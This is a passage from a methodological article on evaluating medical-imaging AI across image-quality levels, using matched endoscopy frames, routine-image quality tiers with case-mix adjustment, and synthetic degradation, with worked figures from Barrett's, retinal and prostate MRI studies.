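5. Give all three frames the same diagnosis, then run the AI on every tier at the same operating threshold.

In both Barrett's studies, a research fellow chose the frames and an expert in Barrett's endoscopy confirmed them. They looked for differences in things the endoscopist controls, such as how clean the lining is, how wide open the esophagus is, and whether the picture is blurred or badly lit.

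Video suits this work because the same patch of lining can be smeared at one moment and clean a few seconds later. Still images are a poorer source because endoscopists tend to discard the bad ones. A fixed recording routine makes it fairly easy to find several frames of one position. In the group's 2024 pilot study, *The use of a real-time computer-aided detection system for visible lesions*, the endoscopist filmed the whole Barrett's segment while slowly withdrawing the endoscope, then made a separate recording every 2 cm.

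The target in these studies was neoplasia, here meaning early cancer or high-grade dysplasia, the stage just before cancer. In the August study, Jong and colleagues labeled an image neoplastic if it showed a visible lesion and the tissue doctors removed contained neoplasia, and non-dysplastic if it showed no visible lesion and every random biopsy was negative. They excluded images with substantial ulcers, scars or severe inflammation. These rules make the labels reliable but leave out confusing cases that clinics see, so the task is easier than real practice in all three quality tiers.

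Within a triplet, the patient, the lesion and the equipment stay the same. Each tier also contains the same share of diseased cases, so disease rate can't make one tier look harder than another. Mistakes in the reference standard are the same in every tier too. For example, random biopsies sample only part of the lining, and if they miss a patient's cancer, all three of that patient's images get the same wrong label.

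The view changes slightly from frame to frame. The endoscope may be closer to the wall in one than in another, or the lesion may sit nearer the edge of the picture. A tester who wants to vary only the blur has to add it by computer.

### Results for a system trained on clean images

For the March 2025 study, Jong and colleagues first built a system in what they describe as the usual way, training it on 1,102 still images from 390 patients. Experts at 15 specialist centers had taken these images under good conditions. They then tested the system on triplets from 61 other patients with neoplasia and 56 without. They trained five versions on different portions of the data and averaged the results.

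They also built a second, "robust" system with three changes. They replaced the still images with about 12,000 video frames of mixed quality from the same patients. They pretrained the system (taught it general visual features before the main task) on 5 million endoscopic images instead of everyday photographs. And they replaced the purely convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighboring patches, with a hybrid that includes a transformer and can also relate distant parts of an image.

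| System | Measure | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | AUC | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| | Sensitivity | 85% | 62% | 47% |
| | Specificity | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| Robust | AUC | 92% | 93% | 85% |
| | Sensitivity | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| | Specificity | 81% | 84% | 77% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its abstract gives three of the robust system's figures one point lower.

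Of the same 61 neoplasia patients, the conventional system missed about 9 in the high-quality frames, 23 in the moderate ones and 32 in the low ones. Because the patients didn't change, the extra misses come from the frames. The moderate tier deserves as much attention as the low one, because AUC fell by only 3 points there while sensitivity fell by 23 points. A tester who reported only AUC would have overlooked most of the decline.

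The robust system lost 10 points of sensitivity between the high and low tiers, compared with 38 for the conventional one. Part of the robust system's overall lead may come from its training data rather than from robustness, because all the test images were video frames and only the robust system had trained on those. But that advantage applies in every tier, so it can't easily explain the smaller drop in sensitivity.

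*Image quality pitfalls in AI* (Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract on an earlier version of the study, had nearly the same results. It reported AUCs of 82%, 79% and 70% for the conventional system on 120 patients. The two versions probably share most of their patients, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

### Results for two versions of a more developed system

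The conventional system in the March study was experimental and had little training data. The August study is a harder test of the idea that training on clean images leaves a system weak on poorer ones, because it includes CADe 1.0, a computer-aided detection (CADe) system that had performed as well as Barrett's experts in an earlier comparison. CADe 1.0 was trained on about 14,000 high-quality images from some 2,500 patients. Its successor, CADe 2.0, has a much larger network and was trained on about 39,000 images, including video frames of varied quality.

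Jong and colleagues tested both on new triplets from 48 patients with neoplasia and 74 without. For many patients they used frames from several positions, so each quality tier had 119 neoplastic and 277 non-dysplastic frames.

| System | Measure | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADe 1.0 | AUC | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| | Sensitivity | 93% | 75% | 61% |
| | Specificity | 67% | 72% | 77% |
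| CADe 2.0 | AUC | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| | Sensitivity | 94% | 82% | 78% |
| | Specificity | 82% | 84% | 89% |

On high-quality frames, the two versions found neoplasia almost equally well. In the low tier, CADe 1.0 missed 46 of the 119 neoplastic frames and CADe 2.0 missed 26. A test with only expert images would have shown that CADe 2.0 raised fewer false alarms, but not that it was much better at finding lesions in poor images.

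The results also suggest that training on more clean images is not enough to prevent a loss of sensitivity on low-quality images. CADe 1.0 had nearly 13 times as many training images as the conventional system from March, and its pretraining also used endoscopic images. Its sensitivity was still 32 points lower on the low tier than on the high tier. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different patients and different people chose the frames.

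Jong and colleagues conclude that CADe 2.0 is ready for clinical implementation, but also call the study exploratory. The results by quality tier better support the narrower claim that CADe 2.0 is a safer choice than CADe 1.0 where poor images are common. CADe 2.0 still missed more than a fifth of the neoplastic frames in the low-quality tier.

The August study tested both versions without endoscopists, so it is also unclear how doctors would have done on these frames. A sensitivity of 61% would be well below that of specialists if they found 90% of the lesions in the same frames, but above it if they found 55%. Testers can show matched triplets to doctors too, but a doctor who has seen the clear frame may remember the lesion when the blurred one comes up. Testers can avoid this by showing each doctor only one frame from each triplet.

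### What hand selection does to the results

Somebody has to decide which frame in a video counts as low quality, and how far performance drops depends on that choice. A selector who picks the worst frame that still shows the esophagus will produce a larger drop than one who picks a slightly smeared frame, though both would call their tier "low". In the August study, CADe 1.0's AUC fell by 12 points between the high and moderate tiers, while the conventional system's fell by 3 in the March study. The gap may reflect a difference between the systems, or the August selector may have chosen worse moderate frames.

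Picking the best, middle and worst frames from each patient's video can also make the tiers relative, so that one patient's moderate frame may be as poor as another's low one. Written cut-offs, such as limits on how much of the lining mucus covers, prevent this because the same limits apply to every patient.

Having an expert confirm how the frames were sorted is a weaker check than having two people grade them independently. It also gives no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how reliably another team would sort the same frames.

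The people who select frames, like the raters, should not know the AI's results. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the final selection before running the AI. Knowing the diagnosis can also bias the selection. For example, a selector may search a cancer patient's video for blurred frames in which the lesion is still recognizable, but accept any blurred frame from a healthy patient.

A better procedure would rely less on the selector's judgment. For CADe 2.0's training set, Jong and colleagues used software to sample video frames that varied widely in content and quality. For the test set, software could similarly draw perhaps 20 frames from each position. Two raters would grade them independently against written criteria, and the software would then pick one frame at random from each tier. This procedure takes more work, but another team could repeat it.

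Even that would not fix another selection problem, caused by requiring a complete triplet. Patients drop out of the test set if their video contains no good frame, as when the esophagus never opens properly or the endoscopist can't get the lining clean. The design therefore measures the effect of poor images only in patients for whom a good image was possible, which leaves out some of the hardest patients in a clinic.

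### When the poor frame does not show the lesion

Giving all three images in a triplet the same diagnosis makes the comparison fair, but if mucus completely covers a tumor in the low-quality image, that image still counts as neoplastic. A negative answer from the AI then counts as a miss, although no reader could have found the tumor there.

In the March study, Jong and colleagues checked that neoplasia was visible in every frame of the neoplastic videos they used for training. They do not describe such a check for the test frames, so some of the misses in the low tier may have been unavoidable. Suppose mucus hid the lesion in 15 of the 119 low-quality neoplastic frames of the August study, and all 15 were among CADe 2.0's 26 misses. Its sensitivity on the frames with a visible lesion would then be 89% (93 of 104), compared with 78% on all 119 frames.

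The 78% is how often the system flags neoplasia when the frame is poor, whatever the reason. The 89% is how often it recognizes lesions that are visible in the frame, which developers can improve with better training. Both can be calculated if an expert who knows where the lesion is marks it as visible, partly visible or hidden in each frame, without knowing the AI's answer.

The system may also make the opposite error, calling a poor frame positive because of a bubble or a shadow. The answer still counts as correct if there is a tumor elsewhere in the picture. In the August study, Jong and colleagues compared the system's outlines of lesions with experts' outlines only on high-quality frames, because they considered experts' outlines on poorer frames unreliable. The sensitivity in the lower tiers may therefore include some positives that were correct by chance. Matched frames can partly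 solve this problem, because an expert can use the clear frame to mark roughly where the lesion is in the poor one. That is enough to tell whether the system flagged the right part of the picture.

### From expert centers to ordinary clinics

All the images in both studies came from expert centers. A poor frame from an expert's video may have been taken before the expert rinsed the lining or while the endoscope was moving. In a community hospital, the whole examination may be hurried, or the lining may never be properly clean. The March paper also lists the type of sedation as a difference that these test sets don't capture. Every image came from Olympus equipment, so the results may not hold for another manufacturer's endoscopes.

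The disease rate in the test sets is artificial. Neoplasia was present in 52% of patients in the March study and in 30% of frames in the August one. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the disease rate, but it heavily affects the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. In the high-quality tier of the August study, about 70% of the frames CADe 2.0 marked as positive showed neoplasia. With one neoplastic frame for every 100 others and the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be about 5%.

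A later competition from the same group found this effect with other systems. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, tested entries from 11 teams on more than 25,000 Barrett's images. They set each system's threshold so that it found 90% of the neoplastic images. On the full test set, which had about one neoplastic image for every seven others, 32% of the images flagged by the winning system were neoplastic. When the researchers resampled the images to a ratio of one to 100, which they consider realistic for surveillance, the figure fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. The competition did not sort images by quality, so it doesn't show whether false alarms would be more common in the poorer ones.

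Matched triplets also can't show how often each tier occurs in practice, since every tier has the same number of frames. CADe 1.0's sensitivity averages 76% across the three tiers, but it would be 88% at a clinic where 80% of neoplastic frames were high quality and the rest were split evenly between moderate and low. To predict performance at a clinic, testers also need to know how many of its images fall in each tier.

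Jong and colleagues acknowledge that images from community hospitals would be better, but say early neoplasia is too rare there to collect enough cases. Their argument is strong for the diseased half of the test set. *Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for detection of Barrett's neoplasia*, a 2024 editorial, likewise notes that most endoscopists rarely encounter early neoplasia. If one surveillance patient in 100 had a visible early lesion, a team would have to record about 4,800 patients to match the 48 with neoplasia in the August study.

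The argument is much weaker for images without neoplasia. Community hospitals see plenty of Barrett's patients who don't have neoplasia, and a team could build triplets from their videos to measure false alarms at each quality level. The team should report that specificity separately, though, because if all the images with neoplasia came from expert centers and all those without it came from community hospitals, an AUC across both could reflect the system's ability to tell the hospitals apart.

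Teams can also collect neoplastic images from routine care. For the competition's training set, Jaspers and colleagues gathered 158 neoplastic and 2,937 non-dysplastic images from routine surveillance at two Dutch medical centers. But these were stored stills, and a team that wanted triplets would have needed the centers to record video.

### Single frames and whole examinations

During a live examination the system receives many frames every second, so it may miss a tumor in a blurred frame and detect it in a clear one a moment later. The 47% sensitivity in the March study's low tier is therefore closer to what would be expected in an examination where the view never improves. It does not mean that the system would miss 53% of cancers in a clinic where some frames are poor.

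The group has begun to test its systems on whole examinations. Its 2024 pilot study included 15 patients with a visible lesion and 15 without. According to the conference abstract *Video based computer aided detection system detects Barrett's neoplasia with high accuracy*, the pilot took place in two specialist hospitals and a Barrett's expert recorded the videos. The pilot therefore offers little evidence about poor images.

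A larger study is to include 200 patients at several centers. Its entry in the Dutch register of medical research, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Evaluation of a real-time computer aided detection and diagnosis system* (2024), gives a planned start in November 2024 and lists it as recruiting that December. In August 2025 Jong and colleagues described their multicenter live evaluation as still under way. Its main measure is the share of neoplasia patients in whom the system detects a visible abnormality at one or more levels of the esophagus, which is closer to what matters to a patient than a result for a single frame. To connect this measure with the tier results, the researchers would also have to grade the quality of the recordings. The March paper mentions plans for randomized trials in community hospitals.

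### Where else matching is feasible

Matching is easiest when a second image costs little and does no harm. Any examination that produces video, such as ultrasound, can supply triplets as endoscopy does. Photographs of the skin or mouth are also easy to repeat.

Retinal photographs are harder to match. Li and colleagues describe a set of 120 pairs that researchers collected by photographing the same eyes repeatedly. The eye moves between shots, so the two pictures do not line up exactly. This is a serious problem for software that learns to repair images pixel by pixel, but a minor one for testing whether an AI system reaches the same diagnosis from both pictures. Clinics that retake blurred photographs could collect such pairs with almost no extra work by keeping the first attempt.

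Li and colleagues consider it unfeasible to get a good image of some patients, such as infants and people with cataracts, by repeating the photograph. For patients with cataracts, testers can instead photograph the retina through the cloudy lens before surgery and again afterwards. The two photographs should be taken close together, and an ophthalmologist should confirm that the retina has not changed between them, because retinal disease may progress and the surgery itself sometimes causes swelling. These pairs usually cover only two of the three quality levels.

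MRI does not expose patients to ionizing radiation, so a team can add a faster, noisier scan to the same visit if the patient agrees to stay longer. The team can also use scans that a hospital repeated because the patient moved. If weeks passed between the two scans, the team has to check that the tumor had not grown or been treated in that time.

Matched images are hard to obtain for X-rays, mammograms and CT scans, because each extra exposure adds radiation and a deliberately poor image brings the patient no benefit. A few pairs do exist, such as those in the CT comparison that Delfino and colleagues cite, where the same liver metastases were counted on standard and low-dose scans. Hospitals also repeat some X-rays after a technical failure, and testers can use both versions if the hospital keeps the rejected one. But these repeat pairs include only the failures that staff noticed, and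 images that staff accepted despite moderate flaws have no better version for comparison.

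## Sorting routine images into quality tiers

When matched images are impractical, testers can sort the images that a clinic already produces by quality. Nobody stages or selects the poor images, so the test includes the faults that occur in practice, at their usual frequency. But each tier contains different patients, often from different hospitals, so a worse result in the low-quality tier may not be due to image quality.

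### How to collect the images

1. Choose a setting like the one where the AI will work, and enroll every eligible patient over a fixed period. If staff choose whom to include, they may leave out people who are hard to photograph.
2. Keep every image, including those that staff would normally delete and retake. Count ungradable images separately.
3. Record each patient's age and other relevant diseases, as well as the site and the device.
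4. Establish the diagnosis with a reference standard that does not depend on the test image or the AI's output. Apply it to every patient, not only to those the AI flags.
5. Have raters grade quality without knowing the diagnosis or the AI's output.
6. Run the AI at the threshold the clinic would use, and report the number of diseased and healthy cases in each tier along with the results.

In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure at ten Danish general practices. Staff photographed the retinas of people with type 2 diabetes during routine visits, and AI software checked the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. About six weeks later, an eye clinic dilated the patients' pupils and took new photographs, which two specialists graded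 without seeing the AI's results. The reference standard was therefore just as good for patients whose first photograph was blurred. Two other graders assessed the quality of the practices' photographs, and the researchers classed 62 of the 336 analyzed photographs as ungradable.

The study departs from the procedure in three ways. The practices recruited whichever patients were convenient, 37 of the 220 patients never had the second examination, and the researchers dropped photographs when the two specialists disagreed about whether disease was present. Dropping those photographs probably removed some of the hardest cases.

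Existing clinical reports are a cheaper reference standard, but they can be biased if the AI was already in use. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) compares software that detects blood clots in the lungs with reports by radiologists who could see the software's output. A radiologist who saw a flag may have reported a subtle clot they would otherwise have missed, which would make the software look more sensitive than it is. The bias may also differ between quality tiers, because radiologists may rely on the AI more when a scan is poor. To avoid this bias, testers can use reports written before the AI was introduced or ask experts to reread the scans without it.

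### Which patients have poor images

Patients with poor retinal photographs tend to be older. Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2012), in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, studied the national screening records of 47,090 people. For 3,567 of them, the first photographs were ungradable and the database held no result from a direct eye examination. These patients had a mean age of 72, compared with about 60 for people with a graded result. They also had a lower average body mass index and slightly lower long-term blood sugar. The age difference was smaller in the Danish study (62.7 against 59.3 for the whole sample), but that study did not enroll anyone over 70.

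Other eye diseases are also common among these patients. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that, in an Indian program, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders called ungradable had a cataract. An AI system that has trouble with older eyes for some reason other than blur will still do worse in the low tier.

Poor images can also come disproportionately from one hospital. Nakai, Froemming and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI cancer detection rate by deep learning-assisted image quality categorization*, studied distortion from gas in the rectum at three centers. One center supplied 22% of the clean scans but 50% of those with severe distortion. It nearly always used a scanner setting that worsens this distortion, while the other two almost never did. A simple comparison of clean and distorted scans would therefore partly reflect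 differences between the hospitals, including their patients and radiologists.

Disease severity also differs between tiers. Fu and colleagues list the retinopathy grade of every photograph in EyeQ. The table below combines their training and test images.

| Retinopathy grade | Good (16,817 images) | Usable (6,435) | Reject (5,540) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Mild | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
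| Moderate | 14.6% | 15.6% | 18.0% |
| Severe | 2.2% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 0.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |

Proliferative disease is ten times as common in the Reject tier as in the Good tier. Mild cases make up 35% of the photographs with any retinopathy in the Good tier, but only 15% in the Reject tier. Bleeding that clouds the view would explain part of this pattern, and grading errors may explain another part. Mild retinopathy consists of tiny spots that blur can hide, so a grader may record a mild case as healthy when the photograph is poor. That risk is another reason to take the diagnosis from a separate examination.

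Poor images do not always come from sicker patients, however. Looker and colleagues followed people with ungradable photographs to their next screening, when 2,554 of them had a usable result. Of these, 14% had retinopathy, compared with 19% of those graded the first time. Everyone in the study had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, so few had disease advanced enough to bleed, and age probably affected image quality more than bleeding did. The comparison leaves out the 28% whose photographs were ungradable again. Still, it means testers need to check the disease mix in their own tiers.

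### How the disease mix can reverse a result

Suppose an AI system detects 95% of severe disease and 70% of mild disease, whatever the image quality. In the high tier, 70% of the diseased patients have mild disease. In the low tier, 30% do. The sensitivities are then

high tier: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%

low tier: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 95% = 87.5%.

The system appears to be ten percentage points better on poor images, although quality has no effect on it at all.

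Published figures suggest real tests could show an effect of about this size. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 consecutive patients. The software flagged all 25 patients with moderate retinopathy but only 59.5% of the 185 with any retinopathy, so it must have found about 85 of the 160 mild cases, or 53%. If it detected mild and moderate cases at those rates at every level of quality, and also found every more advanced case, its sensitivity on EyeQ's disease mix would be 84% in the Good tier, 88% in Usable and 93% in Reject.

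The disease mix also makes Fu and colleagues' own results hard to interpret. They tested three AI systems for retinopathy on the EyeQ tiers, and accuracy was only 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points lower on Reject images than on Good ones. They point out that the systems had trained on images of all qualities, which probably helped. But a larger share of advanced disease in the Reject tier, which is easier to detect, could also have offset some of the harm from poor quality. In addition, about 70% of the photographs show no retinopathy, so overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on those.

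Specificity can also be confounded. People without the target disease in the low tier may have cataracts, scars or other conditions that cause false positives, and matching patients only on disease severity does not correct for this. Testers also need to compare disease-free people of similar age and with similar other conditions across tiers.

### Comparing similar patients

A clinic that wants to know how often the AI will be wrong for its patients with poor images still needs the unadjusted results, from patients like its own. Adjusted results help estimate how much of the difference between tiers is due to image quality, and so how much the clinic might gain from better images.

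The simplest adjustment is to compare the tiers within each band of severity. In the example above, sensitivity is 70% for mild disease in both tiers and 95% for severe disease in both, so the apparent advantage of poor images disappears. But some bands will contain very few cases. In Krogh and colleagues' study, subtracting one results table from the other shows that only 4 of the 62 ungradable photographs came from eyes with retinopathy. The AI flagged 2 of the 4, a sensitivity of 50%, and one more detection would have raised it to 75%, so splitting these cases by severity would be pointless.

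Standardization combines the bands into one figure per tier, using the same disease mix for every tier:

standardized sensitivity = mild share × sensitivity for mild disease + severe share × sensitivity for severe disease.

The next table changes the example so that poor image quality does lower the system's performance. The tiers keep their original disease mixes, and the last column shows the result for each tier if half its cases were mild and half severe.

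| | Mild disease | Severe disease | Unadjusted sensitivity | Standardized sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 70% | 95% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Low tier | 50% | 85% | 74.5% | 67.5% |

Standardizing the disease mix widens the gap from 3 percentage points, which many readers would dismiss, to 15. The standardized gap depends on the mix testers choose, because poor image quality lowers performance more in mild disease. With 70% mild cases, the gap would be 17 points. The disease mix of the intended clinic is usually the best choice, and testers should settle on a mix before they see the results.

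Standardization can also give a few cases a lot of influence. If the low tier in this example had only ten mild cases, one more detection among them would raise its standardized sensitivity by 5 points. If it had none, testers could not calculate the figure. Adding more factors makes this worse because it divides each tier into smaller groups. Two severity bands, three age bands and two devices produce 12 groups per tier.

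Regression can handle more factors because it uses all the cases at once. A common form, logistic regression, models the chance p that the AI detects the disease in a given patient:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × low + c × severe + d × age.

Here "low" is 1 for a low-tier image and 0 otherwise, and "severe" is coded the same way. The software estimates a, b, c and d from the data. A negative b means the AI is less likely to detect disease in a low-tier image than in a high-tier image from a patient of the same age and severity. Testers can use the model to predict the AI's sensitivity in each tier for the same set of patients, which is easier to understand than b.

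The formula above assumes that poor quality changes the log-odds of detection by the same amount in mild and severe disease. Testers can add a term that lets the effect differ, but estimating it takes more cases. If the low tier contains no young patients with mild disease, the statistical model will still produce a prediction for them, based entirely on other kinds of patient.

*Deep learning-based image quality assessment* (Lin, Belue and colleagues, 2024) used regression in a study of 773 men who had surgery for prostate cancer. An AI system sorted their MRI scans into low and high quality, but a radiologist judged whether the cancer had grown beyond the prostate. The men with low-quality scans had smaller prostates and lower PSA levels. The radiologist's specificity was 63% on low-quality scans and 72% on high-quality ones, while sensitivity was similar (75% and 72%).

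The regression adjusted for tumor grade at biopsy and for PSA relative to prostate size. On high-quality scans, men with the lowest level of suspicion had 3.05 times the odds of cancer spread beyond the prostate, compared with men with no suspicion. On low-quality scans, they had 1.76 times the odds, which was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1.54 to 5.86 and 0.63 to 4.24), so the regression does not establish that the radiologist's suspicion was a weaker sign of spread on low-quality scans. The study also included only men who had surgery, which leaves out those who had other treatment, perhaps because of what the MRI showed.

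### Matching patients: the prostate gas study

Matching pairs each patient who has a poor image with one or more similar patients who have good images. Nakai and colleagues did this with prostate MRI. They started with 34,697 exams and kept the 12,947 from men with suspected but not confirmed cancer and no metal implants near the prostate. Gas in the rectum distorts diffusion-weighted images, and the team graded the distortion as mild if it hid about 10% of the prostate, moderate if it hid about 20%, and severe if it hid 30% or more. Software searched for affected scans, and two radiologists checked the 300 image series that looked worst. Including scans that radiologists had graded earlier, this gave 632 affected exams.

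The researchers matched each affected exam with four to six clean exams from the same center, from men of similar age, PSA level and biopsy history. They compared how often the radiologists' original reports had led to a diagnosis of significant cancer in the two groups. AI only helped to sort the images and did not read them.

| Distortion | Affected exams | Cancer detected, affected exams | Cancer detected, matched clean exams |
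|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 141 | 24% | 26% |
| Moderate | 161 | 25% | 24% |
| Mild | 330 | 25% | 22% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for severe distortion runs from 33% fewer detections to 26% more, so a substantial loss is still possible. In the outer part of the prostate, which lies next to the rectum, radiologists detected cancer in 10% of the men with severe distortion and 16% of the men matched to them. That difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.10), but one would expect gas to distort images of this area the most.

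The radiologists could also look at T2-weighted images and usually contrast images, which gas distorts less. Nakai and colleagues suggest that these images helped the radiologists find cancers that the diffusion images hid. An AI system that relies heavily on diffusion images might do much worse on the same scans, so the results are not good evidence that gas is harmless to AI.

The percentages in the table are cancers detected out of all exams, not out of all men with cancer, so they depend on how many of the men had cancer. In a random sample of 774 exams, before matching, 38% of the men with moderate or severe distortion had significant cancer, compared with 26% of the others. The matching was meant to remove such differences, and the researchers report no significant difference in cancer rates afterwards. But they did not match on prostate size, and the prostates in the more distorted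 scans were smaller (a median of 46 mL against 53 mL). At the same PSA level, a smaller prostate usually means a higher risk of cancer. If the men with more distorted scans had slightly more cancer, that could have hidden some of the harm gas did to detection.

Matching, regression and standardization can only account for factors that someone recorded. A patient in pain, for example, may move more in the scanner and also have more advanced disease, but hospitals rarely record pain in a form that researchers can use. Matching also discards patients without a close counterpart, and these may be the most unusual patients.

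Testers should not adjust for anything that image quality changes. If blur makes radiologists less certain, matching patients on the radiologists' suspicion scores would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. The same applies to disease severity when someone judged it from the blurred image.

### Prostate MRI accuracy by PI-QUAL score

Two 2026 studies compared radiologists' accuracy across PI-QUAL levels without adjusting for differences between patients. Cannoletta and colleagues enrolled 246 consecutive men who came to a specialist center for a biopsy after an MRI elsewhere. The AUC for significant cancer was 0.79 on optimal scans and 0.66 on the rest. Van den Kroonenberg and colleagues found a slightly higher AUC on inadequate scans than on better ones. Sensitivity was lower on the inadequate scans (74%, against 83%), but specificity was higher (55%, against 38%).

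The studies divided the quality levels at different points, which may partly explain their conflicting results. Cannoletta and colleagues compared the best level with the two below it, while the Dutch study by van den Kroonenberg and colleagues compared the worst level with the two above it. The patients also differed. Every man in the Cannoletta study had a biopsy, whereas the Dutch study could include only men whose MRI or ultrasound had led to one. That selection affects sensitivity and specificity in both tiers, possibly by different amounts. In the Dutch study, significant cancer was also somewhat more common among the men with inadequate scans (50% against 43%).

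Hospitals that produce poor scans may also have less experienced radiologists, which is another possible confounder. Cannoletta and colleagues also had experts reread all the scans, which helps address this. Rereading raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.78 on the lower-quality scans and from 0.77 to 0.89 on the optimal ones (the starting values differ slightly from those in the study's main comparison). The gap between the tiers shrank only from 0.14 to 0.11, so differences between the original readers explain little of it, though differences between the patients still might. The experts also did about as well on the lower-quality scans as the original readers had on the optimal ones, which suggests that a better reader can make up for a good deal of lost quality.

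### A benchmark of many AI systems

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, applied routine-image tiers to many AI systems at once. Their benchmark tests systems for diabetic retinopathy and signs of glaucoma on ten public sets of retinal photographs, with 532 combinations of system, data set, task and method. Only two of the sets, both from Brazil, have the quality labels that the comparison needs. BRSET contains photographs from desktop cameras and mBRSET contains photographs from mobile devices. For each system, the researchers split the images into adequate and inadequate quality and calculated

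quality gap = |result on adequate images − result on inadequate images|

for accuracy, AUC and several other measures.

The vertical bars mean that the gap is never negative, so a system that does better on poor images gets the same gap as one that does worse by the same amount. They also make random variation look like an effect of image quality. FOCUS calculates a gap whenever the smaller group has at least five images. If a system is right 80% of the time at any quality, its accuracy on five inadequate images could be 60%, 80% or 100% by chance. On average, the gap would be about 13 percentage points, even if the system's accuracy on the adequate images were exactly 80%. Most groups may be much larger than the minimum, but testers should show the group sizes next to the gaps and keep the plus or minus sign.

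A system can also have a small quality gap because it performs poorly on all images. A system that guesses does equally badly on good and poor images, so its AUC gap is zero. In FOCUS, the general-purpose language models that accept images had an average gap of about 5 points, compared with about 11 points for the general image-recognition models. But the language models' mean AUC was only 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the image-recognition models.

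FOCUS does not adjust the gaps for case mix, and Restrepo and colleagues say the benchmark should not be used to show that a system is ready for clinical use. The general image-recognition models had a mean AUC of 0.82 on the desktop photographs and 0.75 on the mobile ones. Restrepo and colleagues caution that this drop does not measure the effect of the camera alone, because the two sets also differ in their patients and labels.

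Both data sets record retinopathy grade and each patient's age and sex, and the researchers have released their code. Other teams could therefore recalculate the retinopathy gaps within bands of severity and age, wherever the groups are large enough.

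## Degrading clean images by computer

Synthetic degradation makes the poor images from the good ones, so testers can compare the AI's results on two versions of the same image without differences between patients affecting the comparison. Patients receive no extra radiation, so the method suits mammograms and CT scans, where matched images are hard to obtain.

### Modeling the faults

Testers should start with faults that the device can produce. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose faults separately for each type of image. For example, they added air bubbles and stain deposits to images of microscope slides, and dark corners to skin photographs because dermatologists' magnifiers produce them.

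Three common faults have simple formulas. In each, x is the brightness of a pixel in the clean image, usually from 0 to 255, and y is its brightness in the degraded image.

Gaussian noise: y = x + n

For each pixel, the software draws n at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. A larger σ makes the image grainier.

Gaussian blur: y = weighted average of x and the pixels around it

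The weight of each pixel is proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is its distance in pixels. A larger σ spreads the average over a wider area.

Contrast change: y = m + c × (x − m)

Here m is the mean brightness of the image. If c is 0.5, a lesion that was 40 levels darker than its surroundings is then only 20 levels darker than them. If c is above 1, contrast increases.

How much a fault matters depends on the lesion. A blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves a bright spot one pixel wide with about 4% of its contrast, but hardly changes the middle of a lesion 30 pixels wide. A test on large breast tumors is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI would still find the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer.

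These formulas are too crude for some devices. A CT scanner reconstructs its image from X-ray measurements at many angles, which gives the noise a texture that independent random noise in each pixel lacks. The software described in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) removes the existing noise from a scan, simulates the X-ray measurements with fewer photons, and reconstructs the image from those. It can also add a simulated steel cylinder to the spine to produce the streaks that metal implants cause, or rotate part of the scan as if the patient had moved.

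### Severity levels and how to plot them

Most tests apply each fault at several strengths, usually five. The five-level scheme comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that added common faults to everyday photographs. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) used six levels on chest X-rays and skin photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) applied the five-level scheme to 12 medical data sets covering nine types of imaging. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) also uses five levels for each of seven simulated MRI faults, though it mainly measures how much a model's internal representation of the scan changes.

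Di Salvo and colleagues summarize the results for each fault as

relative error = AI's errors summed over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's errors summed over the same levels.

AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, serves as a yardstick. Dividing another network's errors by AlexNet's partly adjusts for some faults being harsher than others. Comparing networks on clean images alone can lead a buyer to pick the less robust one. In the tests, the network with the best accuracy on clean images (80.5%, averaged over the data sets) fell to 65.9% on degraded ones, while another fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%.

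A single summary figure doesn't show where performance starts to drop, so testers should also plot results against severity, with one line per fault and the clean images at zero. The plots should include sensitivity and specificity at the clinic's operating threshold. Islam and colleagues found that AUC mostly held steady as images got worse, but the true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold changed.

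Plotting only accuracy would hide even more. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026) describes a test on 640 X-rays of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The error counts below are calculated from the study's published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Images | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
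| Clean | 92% | 26 | 25 |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 76% | 27 | 125 |
| Grayscale noise, σ = 6 | 77% | 35 | 110 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77% | 136 | 11 |

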